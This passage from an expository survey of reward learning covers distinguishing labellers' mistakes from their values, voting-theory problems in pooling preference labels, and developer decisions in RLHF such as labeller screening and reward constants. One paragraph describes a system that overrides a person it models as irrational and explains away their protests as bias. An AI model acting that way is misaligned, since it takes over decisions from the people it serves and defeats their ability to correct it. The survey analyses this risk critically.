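But the learner's model of the person doesn't have to be exact. In many of Chan and colleagues' tests, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' bound, since assuming noisy rationality can be a large error when the person has a strong systematic bias. Both papers are a good reason for developers to study how people make decisions.

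Both studies measured success by comparing the inferred reward with a known one. Hong and colleagues knew where the landing pad was, and Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody has direct access to a real person's reward. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers who asked people to report their rewards would need to know which biases had affected the reports. When a person labels moral questions, the developer has no known reward to compare against, so they cannot check in the same way whether a more elaborate labeller model has brought the inferred reward closer to the labeller's values.

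### Can psychology supply the missing assumption?

Armstrong and Mindermann think that learning values may still be possible. People routinely work out what others want and often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share beliefs about likely rewards and reasonable behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions. Observation alone cannot supply them, but developers could try to build them into a learner.

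Psychology can rule out the strangest explanations of a person's choices, such as that they always do what they most dislike. It helps less when a mistake and a value are both realistic explanations. Suppose a labeller in the trolley case usually leaves the train heading towards five people instead of diverting it towards one. Psychologists call it omission bias when people judge harmful actions more severely than equally harmful inaction. A consequentialist might see that bias in the labeller's answers, while a deontologist would see a correct moral distinction.

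Treating a labeller's leaning as a mistake rather than a value can reverse the learned ethics. Suppose the labeller keeps the train on course in 73 per cent of such cases, which makes the learned reward for staying 1 higher than for diverting. A developer who treats this leaning as a value keeps that reward. A developer who attributes 1.5 of it to omission bias and subtracts that amount gets a reward that favours diverting by 0.5. Both labeller models predict the same answers, and experiments on how common or automatic the tendency is would not show whether it is a mistake.

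Experiments work better for errors about facts. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly tries several options and learns which succeed. A user who overlooks a quarter of all successes experiences an 80 per cent success rate as 60 per cent. This user behaves exactly like an attentive user whose option succeeds 60 per cent of the time, so an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell the two apart.

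The observer can sometimes tell mistakes from values by intervening. Biechy and colleagues simulated users with confirmation bias, who discount evidence against what they already believe. When the observer made an option fail repeatedly, unbiased users abandoned it and biased users kept choosing it. About 16 forced failures were enough to distinguish them reliably. The test can't identify users who only overlook successes, because they perceive failures correctly. Biechy and colleagues also say that developers should never fabricate outcomes for real users, and that a user who persists may be right. Still, the observer can judge error without relying on anyone's ethics, because how often an option succeeds is a matter of fact.

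### Can the person say which answers were mistakes?

A labeller who clicked the wrong button can usually say so, and hardly anyone would dispute it. Moral mistakes are harder to identify. A developer might ask which answers the person regrets, but people can regret a wise decision because it turned out badly, and the apologetic students in the mouse experiment may still have thought their choice right.

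People's views about their own rationality also change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky of the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of decision theory. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. In other research, the order of questions affected how people assessed their own values. A developer who relies on self-assessment therefore has to decide which arguments to present and in what order.

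Another approach is to give priority to higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to want. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. Most people would count the craving as the mistake. Sotala also describes a task in which children receive the treats on whichever tray they don't point to. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and so receive two, although they understand the rule. Sotala presumes that the children would not want a learner to conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

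In these examples, most observers also endorse the higher-order preference. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is a harder case. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing he should turn Jim in, and he condemns himself for his sympathy. A learner that always followed higher-order preferences would treat Huck's sympathy as the error. Most readers today would say that his conscience was wrong, but they are relying on their own moral views about slavery.

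Sotala faces a similar problem with wanting and liking, which have separate mechanisms in the brain. He favours liking as the guide to what matters, but presents this as a preliminary conjecture based on intuition. A person who puts duty before enjoyment could reasonably object.

### Who sets the standard?

A developer can call a label an error only if it fails to meet some standard. Shapira and colleagues interpret a reward that favours wrong answers as a fault in the specification when a program can check the answers. If the reward comes from people's preferences instead, Shapira and colleagues interpret a consistent leaning as a sign of what the labellers favoured. Labellers' preference for agreeable answers counts as a bias only if the developer wanted something else, such as the truth.

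Xing defines the reward that the labels are meant to measure as "the evaluation the principal wants the human to apply", where the principal is the party who sets the criterion, here the developer. Under this definition, a labeller who sincerely applies a different moral criterion gives inaccurate measurements.

Other methods use expert judgement as the standard. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how individual labels affect a reward model's performance, and uses the estimates to detect biased labels and guide non-expert labellers towards expert judgement. This is sensible for the chest-pain example, where doctors know more about which answer is safe, but doctors have no comparable authority on whether past drinking should count against a patient in the queue for a kidney.

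A developer can also change how people label instead of changing the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores ways of getting people to label as the learner assumes they do. In one of its models, people compare the total reward in two clips. In another, they compare how far the behaviour in each fell short of the best available. The two models can rank a clip of a careful driver hit by a falling branch differently, because the outcome is bad but the decisions were good. Whether to judge results or decisions is a moral question, and training labellers to follow one of these models teaches them an answer to it.

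Whether the system classifies a judgement as a mistake or a value also affects how much it defers to people. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system built to serve a person's inferred reward can score higher on that reward by overriding someone it models as irrational. A system that attributes the trolley labels to omission bias would divert the train against the labeller's stated judgement, and could attribute any protest from the labeller to the same bias.

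## When labellers disagree, whose view does the reward adopt?

When labellers disagree, a reward fitted to their pooled labels reflects a compromise that may match none of their views. Under ideal conditions, it ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to each of the others. This rule can rank another option above one that a majority prefers to every alternative. It can also give a minority's urgent need less weight than a majority's mild preference.

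Labellers often disagree. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of two preference datasets, in which labellers disagreed on more than 30 per cent of the examples. Zhang and colleagues attributed fewer than a quarter of these disagreements to pure error. The major public datasets usually do not show disagreement, because they contain only one label per example, from either one person or a consensus.

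### One score from many opinions

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's income, religion or mood. The reward model's input is only a prompt and an answer, so the model has to give one score to an answer that different people would score differently.

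Their theorem identifies how this score ranks the options. Let p(a, b) be the share of labels that favour option a over option b. With n options, the Borda count of a is its average share:

$$B(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to the pooled labels provably ranks the options by Borda count if labellers compare every pair equally often, the number of labels is unlimited, and the reward model can give each option any score.

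The proof compares each option's predicted wins with its actual wins. At the best possible fit, the totals are equal for every option:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}} = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

If the left side were smaller, raising the reward of a would improve the fit. Suppose a has a higher Borda count than b, but the fit gives a an equal or lower reward. Then a's predicted chance of beating any third option is no higher than b's, and its predicted chance of beating b is at most one half. So a cannot have more predicted wins than b. But a has more actual wins, which contradicts the equation, so a must have the higher reward.

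The theorem applies whatever the hidden context is, so slips and passing moods count in the same way as moral convictions.

### A mild majority and a minority in need

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Most users come from wealthier families and would rather see something else.

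Suppose that 80 per cent of users gain 1 from hiding the information, and 20 per cent gain 10 from seeing it. The average gain is 0.8 from hiding it and 2 from showing it. But if everyone labels according to their own interest, 80 per cent of the labels favour hiding, and the learned reward for hiding is 1.39 higher. The labels would be the same if the minority gained 1,000 instead of 10.

Inconsistent answers would narrow the gap. If each user chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, those with a gain of 1 would favour hiding only 73 per cent of the time, while those with a gain of 10 would almost always favour showing. Hiding would then receive 58 per cent of all labels, and its lead would fall to 0.34. The majority's inconsistent answers show that its preference is mild, but the minority already chooses the same option almost every time, so a very strong need produces nearly the same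 labels as a fairly strong one.

More comparisons of the same kind can't solve this problem in general. Suppose half of the users gain 3 from an option and the other half lose 1, so the average is a gain of 1. If the first half instead gain 1 and the second half lose 3, the average is a loss of 1. When people always label in their own interest, both populations produce a 50–50 split, so no learner can distinguish them from the labels.

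The Borda order matches the order of average gains when people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every option and are independent across options. The student-aid case breaks this condition because the strong feelings are all about one item. Even in that case, using the average is a moral choice, and it requires some way to compare one person's gain with another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues think the average would have served the students better, but warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

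### A third option can change the winner

With more than two options, the reward can also go against the majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five people's favourite colours. In an equivalent example with three answers, three people prefer A to B and B to C, while two people prefer B to C and C to A.

| Comparison | Votes for the first answer | Votes for the second answer |
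|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 2 |
| A against C | 3 | 2 |
| B against C | 5 | 0 |

A majority prefers A to B, and a majority prefers A to C. But B gets 7 votes in total, A gets 6 and C gets 2, so B wins the Borda count. The Bradley–Terry fit puts B about 0.3 above A and predicts that 58 per cent of people will choose B over A, when only 40 per cent do. If the developer removes C, only the comparison between A and B remains, and A wins it by 3 to 2.

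There is a case for B winning, since everyone ranks it first or second, while two people rank A last. But the Borda winner isn't always the best compromise by other measures. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a similar set of votes in which the majority favourite has by far the highest average utility, at 6 against 2.8 for the Borda winner.

C could be B with slightly clumsier wording. Everyone would prefer B to C, and adding C to the comparisons would be enough to make B win. Language models produce many nearly identical answers, so the number of versions of each view in the dataset can influence which view wins. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), Procaccia and colleagues showed in 2025 that suitably reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can make the result robust to such near-copies.

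The ranking also depends on how often each pair is compared. In the example, A moves into first place once labellers compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either with C. So a developer, or an active-learning algorithm that picks informative comparisons, can change the ranking without changing anyone's opinion. A developer also can't tell from the votes alone whether the labellers disagree. The votes here are almost the same as in Xing's example from the previous section, where labellers agreed on the best answer but often failed to notice a flaw.

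### A reason to mislabel

Labellers who understand the rule can gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's three supporters label C above B, though they prefer B, the totals become 6 for A, 5 for C and 4 for B, and A wins. The other two people like A least, so they might respond by labelling C above B as well. C would then win with 7 votes to A's 6, even though all five people prefer B to C.

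Siththaranjan and colleagues derive this incentive from voting theory and offer no cases of labellers acting on it. A contractor paid by the hour has little reason to act on it. Users who care how a chatbot discusses abortion or a war have more reason to, and they could coordinate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that contributors may influence the result by choosing which comparisons to submit.

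Another voting rule would not entirely remove the incentive to vote falsely. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule always picks one winner and at least three options can win, a voter can sometimes gain by voting falsely, unless one person dictates the result.

### When everyone agrees and the reward doesn't

The Borda theorem assumes that the reward model can give each option any score. Real reward models have to generalise to new answers, and typically compute a score as a weighted sum of the answer's features, with learned weights. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that this restriction can make the outcome worse.

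Ge and colleagues test rules for combining labellers' preferences against two axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if every labeller prefers one answer to another, the reward must rank that answer higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to match the majority on every pair of answers whenever some set of weights can do so. The unrestricted Borda count always satisfies Pareto optimality but can violate pairwise majority consistency. Ge and colleagues prove that with a linear reward, the Bradley–Terry fit and a broad family of similar methods can violate both.

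Their proof starts with three answers described by two features, which can be called directness and accuracy for illustration. Answer A has directness 2 and accuracy 1, B has 1 and 1, and C has 0 and 0. Three labellers value both features equally, so they rank the answers A, B, C. Two others also value accuracy but dislike directness twice as much as they value accuracy, so they rank them C, B, A. The best Bradley–Terry fit puts B's reward halfway between those of A and C. Directness alone gives this spacing, so the fit gives directness a weight of 0.27 and accuracy a weight of zero, even though all five labellers value accuracy.

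Suppose we now add a near-copy of each answer that is 0.001 less direct and 0.002 more accurate. All five labellers prefer each copy to its original. But the copies are so close to the originals that these votes barely affect the weights, and the reward still ranks every original above its copy.

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It adds a requirement to respect unanimous preferences to the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat by majority. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that produces fewer violations than the linear Bradley–Terry fit on synthetic and real data. The impossibility result concerns the worst case, so it shows that violations can happen but not how often. It also assumes the features are fixed.

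### How much can pooling cost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much utility users lose. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. Each user has their own utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses by their own Bradley–Terry model, in which a number k sets how consistently they pick the option with higher utility for them.

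Some distortion is unavoidable. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

when there are many options. For k = 5, this is about 2.5. The proof resembles the student-aid case. Suppose that 20 per cent of users value one special answer at 1 and the rest at 0, while the other 80 per cent value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. All comparisons then come out almost exactly even, but the special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08. If users supply several comparisons each, a method could in principle use the patterns in each person's answers to find the special one. That gives developers a reason to record which labels come from the same person.

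The Borda count has a distortion of at most the square of this expression, about 6.4 for k = 5. RLHF can do much worse when the penalty for drifting from the original model limits which answers it can give. For example, nearly everyone might value a popular answer at 1, a passable one at 0.1 and a niche one at 0, while two users in 10,000 value only the niche answer. With k = 10, the majority rejects both weaker answers almost every time they are compared with the popular one, so its slight preference for the passable answer over the niche one has little effect on the ranking. The minority's votes are then enough to put the niche answer ahead of the passable one. If the trained model can rarely produce the popular answer, it will choose the niche answer over the passable one, even though the niche answer's average utility is 500 times lower.

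This case is deliberately extreme. Comparisons with the popular answer must outnumber comparisons between the other two by more than 20,000 to one, even though the original model almost never gives the popular answer. Developers often collect comparisons between the model's own answers, which would avoid such a mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can get when comparisons are collected this way.

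They recommend Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't fit a reward. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in an average head-to-head vote. Its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum given above, however the developer selects the pairs. Without a drift penalty, it matches a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues also favour. In the example with five people, it always gives answer A. If majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A by equal margins, it gives each answer a third of the time.

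But a model trained with Nash learning would still hide the student-aid information, because 80 per cent of users vote against it. Nash learning prevents the Borda count from overriding a majority, though it doesn't settle the moral question of whether the majority should prevail.

### A defence of RLHF

Xiao and colleagues replied to such criticisms in 2025. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), they showed that when only one person labels each comparison, RLHF does respect pairwise majorities and picks an option that beats all others if one exists. Many datasets are labelled this way.

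When the reward can score each option freely and each pair has one label, an option that wins all its comparisons also has the highest Borda count. If the labels contain no cycles, ranking the options by number of wins reproduces the labels' order exactly.

However, when each pair has only one label, that label may differ from the majority view. Suppose each pair in the earlier example is labelled by one of the five people, picked at random each time. A wins both of its comparisons only 36 per cent of the time, B wins both of its comparisons 40 per cent of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24 per cent. The reward follows the recorded labels, but whose view they record depends on chance. Over a large dataset, a reward model that generalises across similar prompts will again pool many people's judgements, and the Borda problem can return.

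### A distribution instead of a number

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a distribution of possible scores. A wide distribution indicates that some hidden context strongly affects how people judge the answer. They tested this on HH-RLHF, where labellers chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. The type of prompt often revealed which criterion applied, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the other criterion.

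They then used 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25 per cent of the pairs. One version of the distributional model did so in 32 per cent when they compared average scores, but in only 13 per cent when they compared scores near the bottom of each distribution. The distributional model's accuracy in judging helpfulness on harmless prompts was 66 per cent, against 68 for the ordinary model. The experiment did not train a chatbot on these reward models, and the disagreement came from two sets of instructions, not from different moral values.

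Scoring an answer by the low end of its score distribution is cautious, and it nearly gives objectors a veto. This makes sense for instructions on building a weapon, but for advice about contraception it could let a small group of strong objectors determine what everyone else can read.

### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer can also train the system to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. Xu and colleagues describe MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), as a method of this kind. In the student-aid example, low-income students lose 10 if the system hides the information, while the others lose 1 if it shows it, so the method would show it. This follows the idea, familiar from John Rawls's theory of justice, that the worst off come first.

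The result depends on which groups the developer recognises and how it compares their losses. If one user in a hundred would lose 11 by seeing the information, and the developer counts these users as a separate group, the same rule hides it from everyone. Averaging has the opposite weakness, since a group that small would barely change the average, however good its reasons.

### A set of rewards that mirrors the labellers

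*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses several weighted rewards and trains a separate version of the model on each. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the rewards that favour the first answer equals the share of labellers who prefer it. In the example with five people, a reward that ranks A, B, C and has a weight of 60 per cent, together with one that ranks B, C, A and has a weight of 40 per cent, reproduces every vote share exactly.

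The set can be small. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of rewards needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many labellers there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they add rewards one at a time, training each to reduce the remaining error. In their experiments, these sets matched labellers' vote shares better than any single reward could.

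The method doesn't require a record of who gave which label, but as a result its rewards may not match anyone's actual views. If half of the labellers rank A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every comparison is tied and B is everyone's second choice. Every comparison is also tied if half rank B, A, C and half C, A, B, but then A is everyone's second choice. A calibrated set of rewards can therefore match one population's votes while representing the other's views.

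Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove rewards that disagree with the population unusually often, so that no version of the model promotes an extreme view. They prove that this does limited damage to calibration, but the guarantee is weak on contested questions. If the best single reward disagrees with a random labeller 20 per cent of the time, and the developer removes only rewards that disagree more than 60 per cent of the time, the theorem still allows up to half of the set's weight to be removed. The developer who chooses the cut-off also decides which minority views are too extreme to keep.

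Halpern and colleagues describe three ways the developer can then use the set. The system can present several views or combine them into one answer, it can choose the version that fits the user's stated preferences, or it can pick a version at random according to the weights. With random selection, low-income students would have a four-in-five chance of missing the student-aid information in any one conversation. Choosing by the user's preferences would serve these students much better, but only if they know what to ask for or the system has information about them.

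Matching the overall share of people who prefer each option is a weak test of whether a system represents people fairly. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of two equally large groups, in which 80 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second prefer option A. A model that predicts 20 per cent for the first group and 80 per cent for the second is badly wrong about both, but still matches the overall share of 50 per cent.

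### Different favourites, same acceptable answers

All these methods start from people's preferences between answers. But people who disagree about which answer is best may still find the same answers acceptable, and a forced choice can't show this. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the question of when Malaysia became independent. One person may prefer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another 1963, when Malaysia was formed, while both accept either answer.

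Twenty Malaysian participants judged chatbot answers to 107 prompts on value-laden local topics. Three participants saw each prompt with three answers, and they could accept as many answers as they liked. On 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two of the answers were acceptable to at least two of the three participants. Keeping only the most widely accepted answer would discard the other acceptable ones.

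This figure is weaker evidence of hidden agreement than it seems. Participants accepted 65 per cent of answers. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80 per cent of the prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The study does show that people often accept more than one answer to a prompt. Their written explanations, some of which appealed to coherent local or cultural considerations, are better evidence of whether they accept the same answers for shared reasons.

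Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, and RLHF need not discard the runner-up as completely as their single-winner rule does. If people who accept both answers choose between them almost at random, the two answers will receive similar rewards. The model will then still give both answers after light optimisation, though heavy optimisation can still make it strongly favour the one that labellers slightly prefer.

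Asking what people accept also changes the moral standard. It favours answers that few people reject over answers that many people love, and it treats a grudging "acceptable" the same as an enthusiastic one. This might solve the student-aid chatbot's problem. Wealthier students may not object to a short note about grants, even if they would rather see something else, but a developer wouldn't learn this by asking only which answer they preferred.

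## What does the developer decide before anyone gives a label?

Even if every label comes from a user, the developer decides who labels, which cases they see, what instructions they get, which answers they can give, how those answers become numbers, and which labels to throw away. Any of these decisions can change the reward, even when no labeller changes their mind. A developer of language models also picks a pretrained model to build on, which already has biases.

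In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave an unusually full account of such decisions. They described how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF and a forerunner of ChatGPT, and asked whose preferences the model had learned.

### Who labels?

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It screened candidates by how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers, with a soft cut-off of 75 per cent. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. A candidate who disagreed with the researchers on three test items in ten would fall below the cut-off, whether from carelessness or a considered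 difference of opinion. Such screening can therefore exclude people who disagree with the developer before anyone gives a label.

The contractors who passed agreed with one another on 73 per cent of comparisons. They may all have favoured the same answer in each pair and picked it 84 per cent of the time, or they may have held firm but different views on some pairs. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

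Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors, without the screening test, to check whether the results depended on the particular people they had chosen. This group produced no training data, but preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. In another test, reward models trained on four-fifths of the labellers predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for the labellers whose choices they were trained on. The quirks of individual contractors evidently mattered little, but neither test measured how a broader public would have judged the answers.

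Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how labellers' backgrounds affect the trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on ratings from different groups. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without fitting a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the results, and its scores agreed with human experts' judgements 85 per cent of the time.

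Men rated toxicity 18 per cent lower than women did. This figure comes from an ordinal regression, so it probably describes the odds of a higher rating. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than models trained on men's, by 0.035 on the judge's scale. Liberal participants rated emotional awareness lower than conservatives did, and White participants rated it lower than Black participants did. Models trained on the liberal and White participants' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness, by 0.049 and 0.046 respectively. In all three comparisons, the models trained on the stricter group's ratings improved more.

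People within each group still disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity ratings within the groups. A model trained on women's ratings therefore reflects an average of conflicting ratings, and a developer who recruits a few women cannot assume that their ratings represent those of other women.

### Which cases do they see?

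Most of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model came from customers who had tried earlier versions on OpenAI's website. OpenAI had admitted these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which biased the group towards those employees' networks. Each customer could contribute up to 200 prompts, so heavy users could shape the range of cases far more than occasional ones. About 96 per cent of the data was in English. Only about 1 per cent of the reward model's training prompts asked for a moral judgement, so the model had to judge moral advice largely by generalising from labels about other things.

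In ReQueST, a search selects the cases for the user to label, but the developer sets how realistic they must be. Reddy and colleagues put no weight on realism in the map task, so a query could land anywhere, including in the trap that the agent seldom reached during training. In car racing, they required every clip to start from a recorded state and follow the learned dynamics. Both settings suited their tasks, and the map agent learned its task only with the low setting, because under a strict demand for realism the user would not have seen the trap. Even a user who knew the trap was unsafe would have had no chance to label it.

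### What do the instructions say?

Ouyang and colleagues wrote the instructions for InstructGPT's labellers and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". They explained that training a model to refuse harmful requests raised difficult design questions, which they left for later work.

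A labeller following the instructions could therefore prefer a helpful but risky answer during training and reject the same answer during evaluation. The reward model learned only from the training labels. Someone who saw those labels without the instructions might conclude that the contractors cared little about harm.

Instructions rarely settle every trade-off. The evaluation guidelines allowed labellers to favour a "much more helpful" answer that was only "slightly less" truthful or harmless, provided the stakes were low. The developer set the order of priorities, but each labeller had to judge what counted as "much" and "slightly", and so partly decided how much extra helpfulness could make up for a loss of truthfulness or harmlessness.

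Instructions to labellers can also affect behaviour that their writers did not have in mind. When someone asked what would happen if you fired a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it, although the pumpkin would almost certainly be destroyed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it gave such answers partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, or admitting uncertainty. They did not test this by training a second model under different instructions.

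### Which answers can they give?

Early in the InstructGPT project, labellers recorded whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. These are easier to answer reliably, but a labeller who foresaw some other harm could no longer record it under a general question about harm.

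ReQueST has three labels: good, neutral and unsafe. In the trolley case, a user might think that staying on course and diverting the train are both unsafe, but that harming five people is much worse. If they label both actions "unsafe", the two actions get the same reward. To show that they prefer the less harmful action, they would have to label it neutral or good, even though they think it is unsafe.

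More detailed scales preserve more of what labellers think. Ali and colleagues converted their five-point toxicity ratings into three-point and two-point versions and trained models on each. Compared with models that had no fine-tuning, toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point ratings, 0.225 with the three-point version and 0.198 with the two-point version. Some of the two-point version's shortfall may come from having less data, because it left out neutral ratings. The participants had also all answered on the five-point scale, so the experiment measures what a developer loses by simplifying answers afterwards. People who faced a yes-or-no question from the start might have answered differently.

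### How much danger can a gain buy?

In ReQueST, the developer's constants turn the user's labels into numbers. The reward for a step is the average of the constants, weighted by the predicted probability of each label:

$$\text{reward} = P(\text{good})\,R_{\text{good}} + P(\text{neutral})\,R_{\text{neutral}} + P(\text{unsafe})\,R_{\text{unsafe}}$$

In the map task, Reddy and colleagues set the reward at 1 for a good step, 0 for a neutral step and −10 for an unsafe step, to encourage the agent to avoid the trap. In car racing, they used 10, 0 and −1, so that the agent would not drive too cautiously. Only the ratio between these values matters, because multiplying them all by the same positive number would not change the agent's choices. Relative to the reward for a good step, the penalty for an unsafe step is 100 times as large in the map task as in car racing.

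Suppose an agent can take a route with three good steps and no unsafe ones, or a shortcut with four good steps and five unsafe ones, with all other steps neutral. With the racing constants, the shortcut scores 35 and the safe route 30, so the agent takes the shortcut. With the map constants and the same user labels, the shortcut scores −46 and the safe route 3, so the agent takes the safe route.

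The constants also determine how much risk the agent will accept when the reward model's prediction is uncertain. If a step is either good or unsafe, and u is the probability of "unsafe", the reward is 1 − 11u with the map constants and 10 − 11u with the racing constants. The table shows the consequences.

| | Map constants | Racing constants |
|---|---|---|
| Good steps needed to offset one unsafe step | 10 | 0.1 |
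| Highest probability of "unsafe" at which the step still beats a neutral one | 9% | 91% |
| Reward for a good step that labellers call unsafe 10% of the time | −0.1 | 8.9 |
| Reward for an unsafe step that labellers call good 10% of the time | −8.9 | 0.1 |

Random errors in comparisons preserve the order of the options, but with these constants a 10 per cent error rate is enough to change it. A good step then ranks below a neutral one on the map, and an unsafe step ranks above a neutral one in the race.

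If many users labelled the same step, the constants would also determine how many of them must object to block it. When everyone labels the step either good or unsafe, the map constants make it worse than a neutral step once more than one person in eleven objects. With the racing constants, more than ten in eleven must object. A developer who picked these numbers to tune an agent's driving would also have decided whether a small minority could block a step or nearly everyone would have to object.

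More labels cannot correct the constants. The user may notice a car cutting across the grass in a high-reward clip, but if the reward model already classifies those steps as unsafe, labelling them "unsafe" again will not increase the penalty. The user could stop the car from crossing the grass only by giving false labels, such as calling the good steps on that route neutral.

Reddy and colleagues' settings are reasonable for a video game, where driving on the grass hurts nobody. On a real road, "unsafe" might mean touching a kerb or hitting a pedestrian, and both would receive the same penalty. Reddy and colleagues say the method could also work with numerical rewards, and that they used categories to simplify the experiments and make labelling easier. Numerical rewards would let users themselves state how much better or worse one outcome is than another, but that is a harder question to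 answer.

Developers of language models also have to balance one quality against another. When Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity and emotional-awareness ratings together, toxicity fell by 0.159, compared with 0.243 with toxicity ratings alone. Emotional awareness was about the same in both cases. The training method made a bigger difference, as the combined ratings reduced toxicity by only 0.020 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning.

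### Which labels does the developer discard?

About three people rated each answer in Ali and colleagues' study, and the raters disagreed on 85 per cent of the answers. The researchers tried five ways of handling this disagreement and measured how much each reduced toxicity.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
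| Take a majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The last row is weak evidence, because only about 260 of the 1,761 answers had unanimous ratings, and training on so few would have a small effect anyway. Comparing averaging with majority voting is a better test, since both turn each answer's ratings into a single label. If two people rate an answer's toxicity at 2 and a third rates it at 5, a majority vote records 2, but the average is 3 because it includes the third person's rating.

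A lower toxicity score does not show that a model represents people more fairly. GPT-4o-mini scored every model by the same standard, and the outvoted raters were not asked whether they preferred the result. A developer who wanted a model to discuss offensive material frankly might even consider some of the reduction a loss.

With small panels, the rule for breaking ties can also matter. Chua and colleagues worked out which of three answers to each prompt would win if a developer kept only the most widely accepted one. The answer in position A won 57 prompts and the one in position B won 36, although participants accepted B more often overall, 220 times against 212. Three judges produce many ties, so A's lead may partly reflect how the ties were broken. Removing inconsistent labellers is a similar decision, and it may also remove discerning ones.

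### What does the pretrained model bring?

Developers usually build a reward model by adapting a pretrained language model to produce a score. Christian, Thompson and colleagues examined whether the original model's leanings survive this process in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). They gave 54 prompts, such as a request to name the greatest thing ever in one word, to ten leading open reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. For each prompt, they used each model to score every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary as a possible answer.

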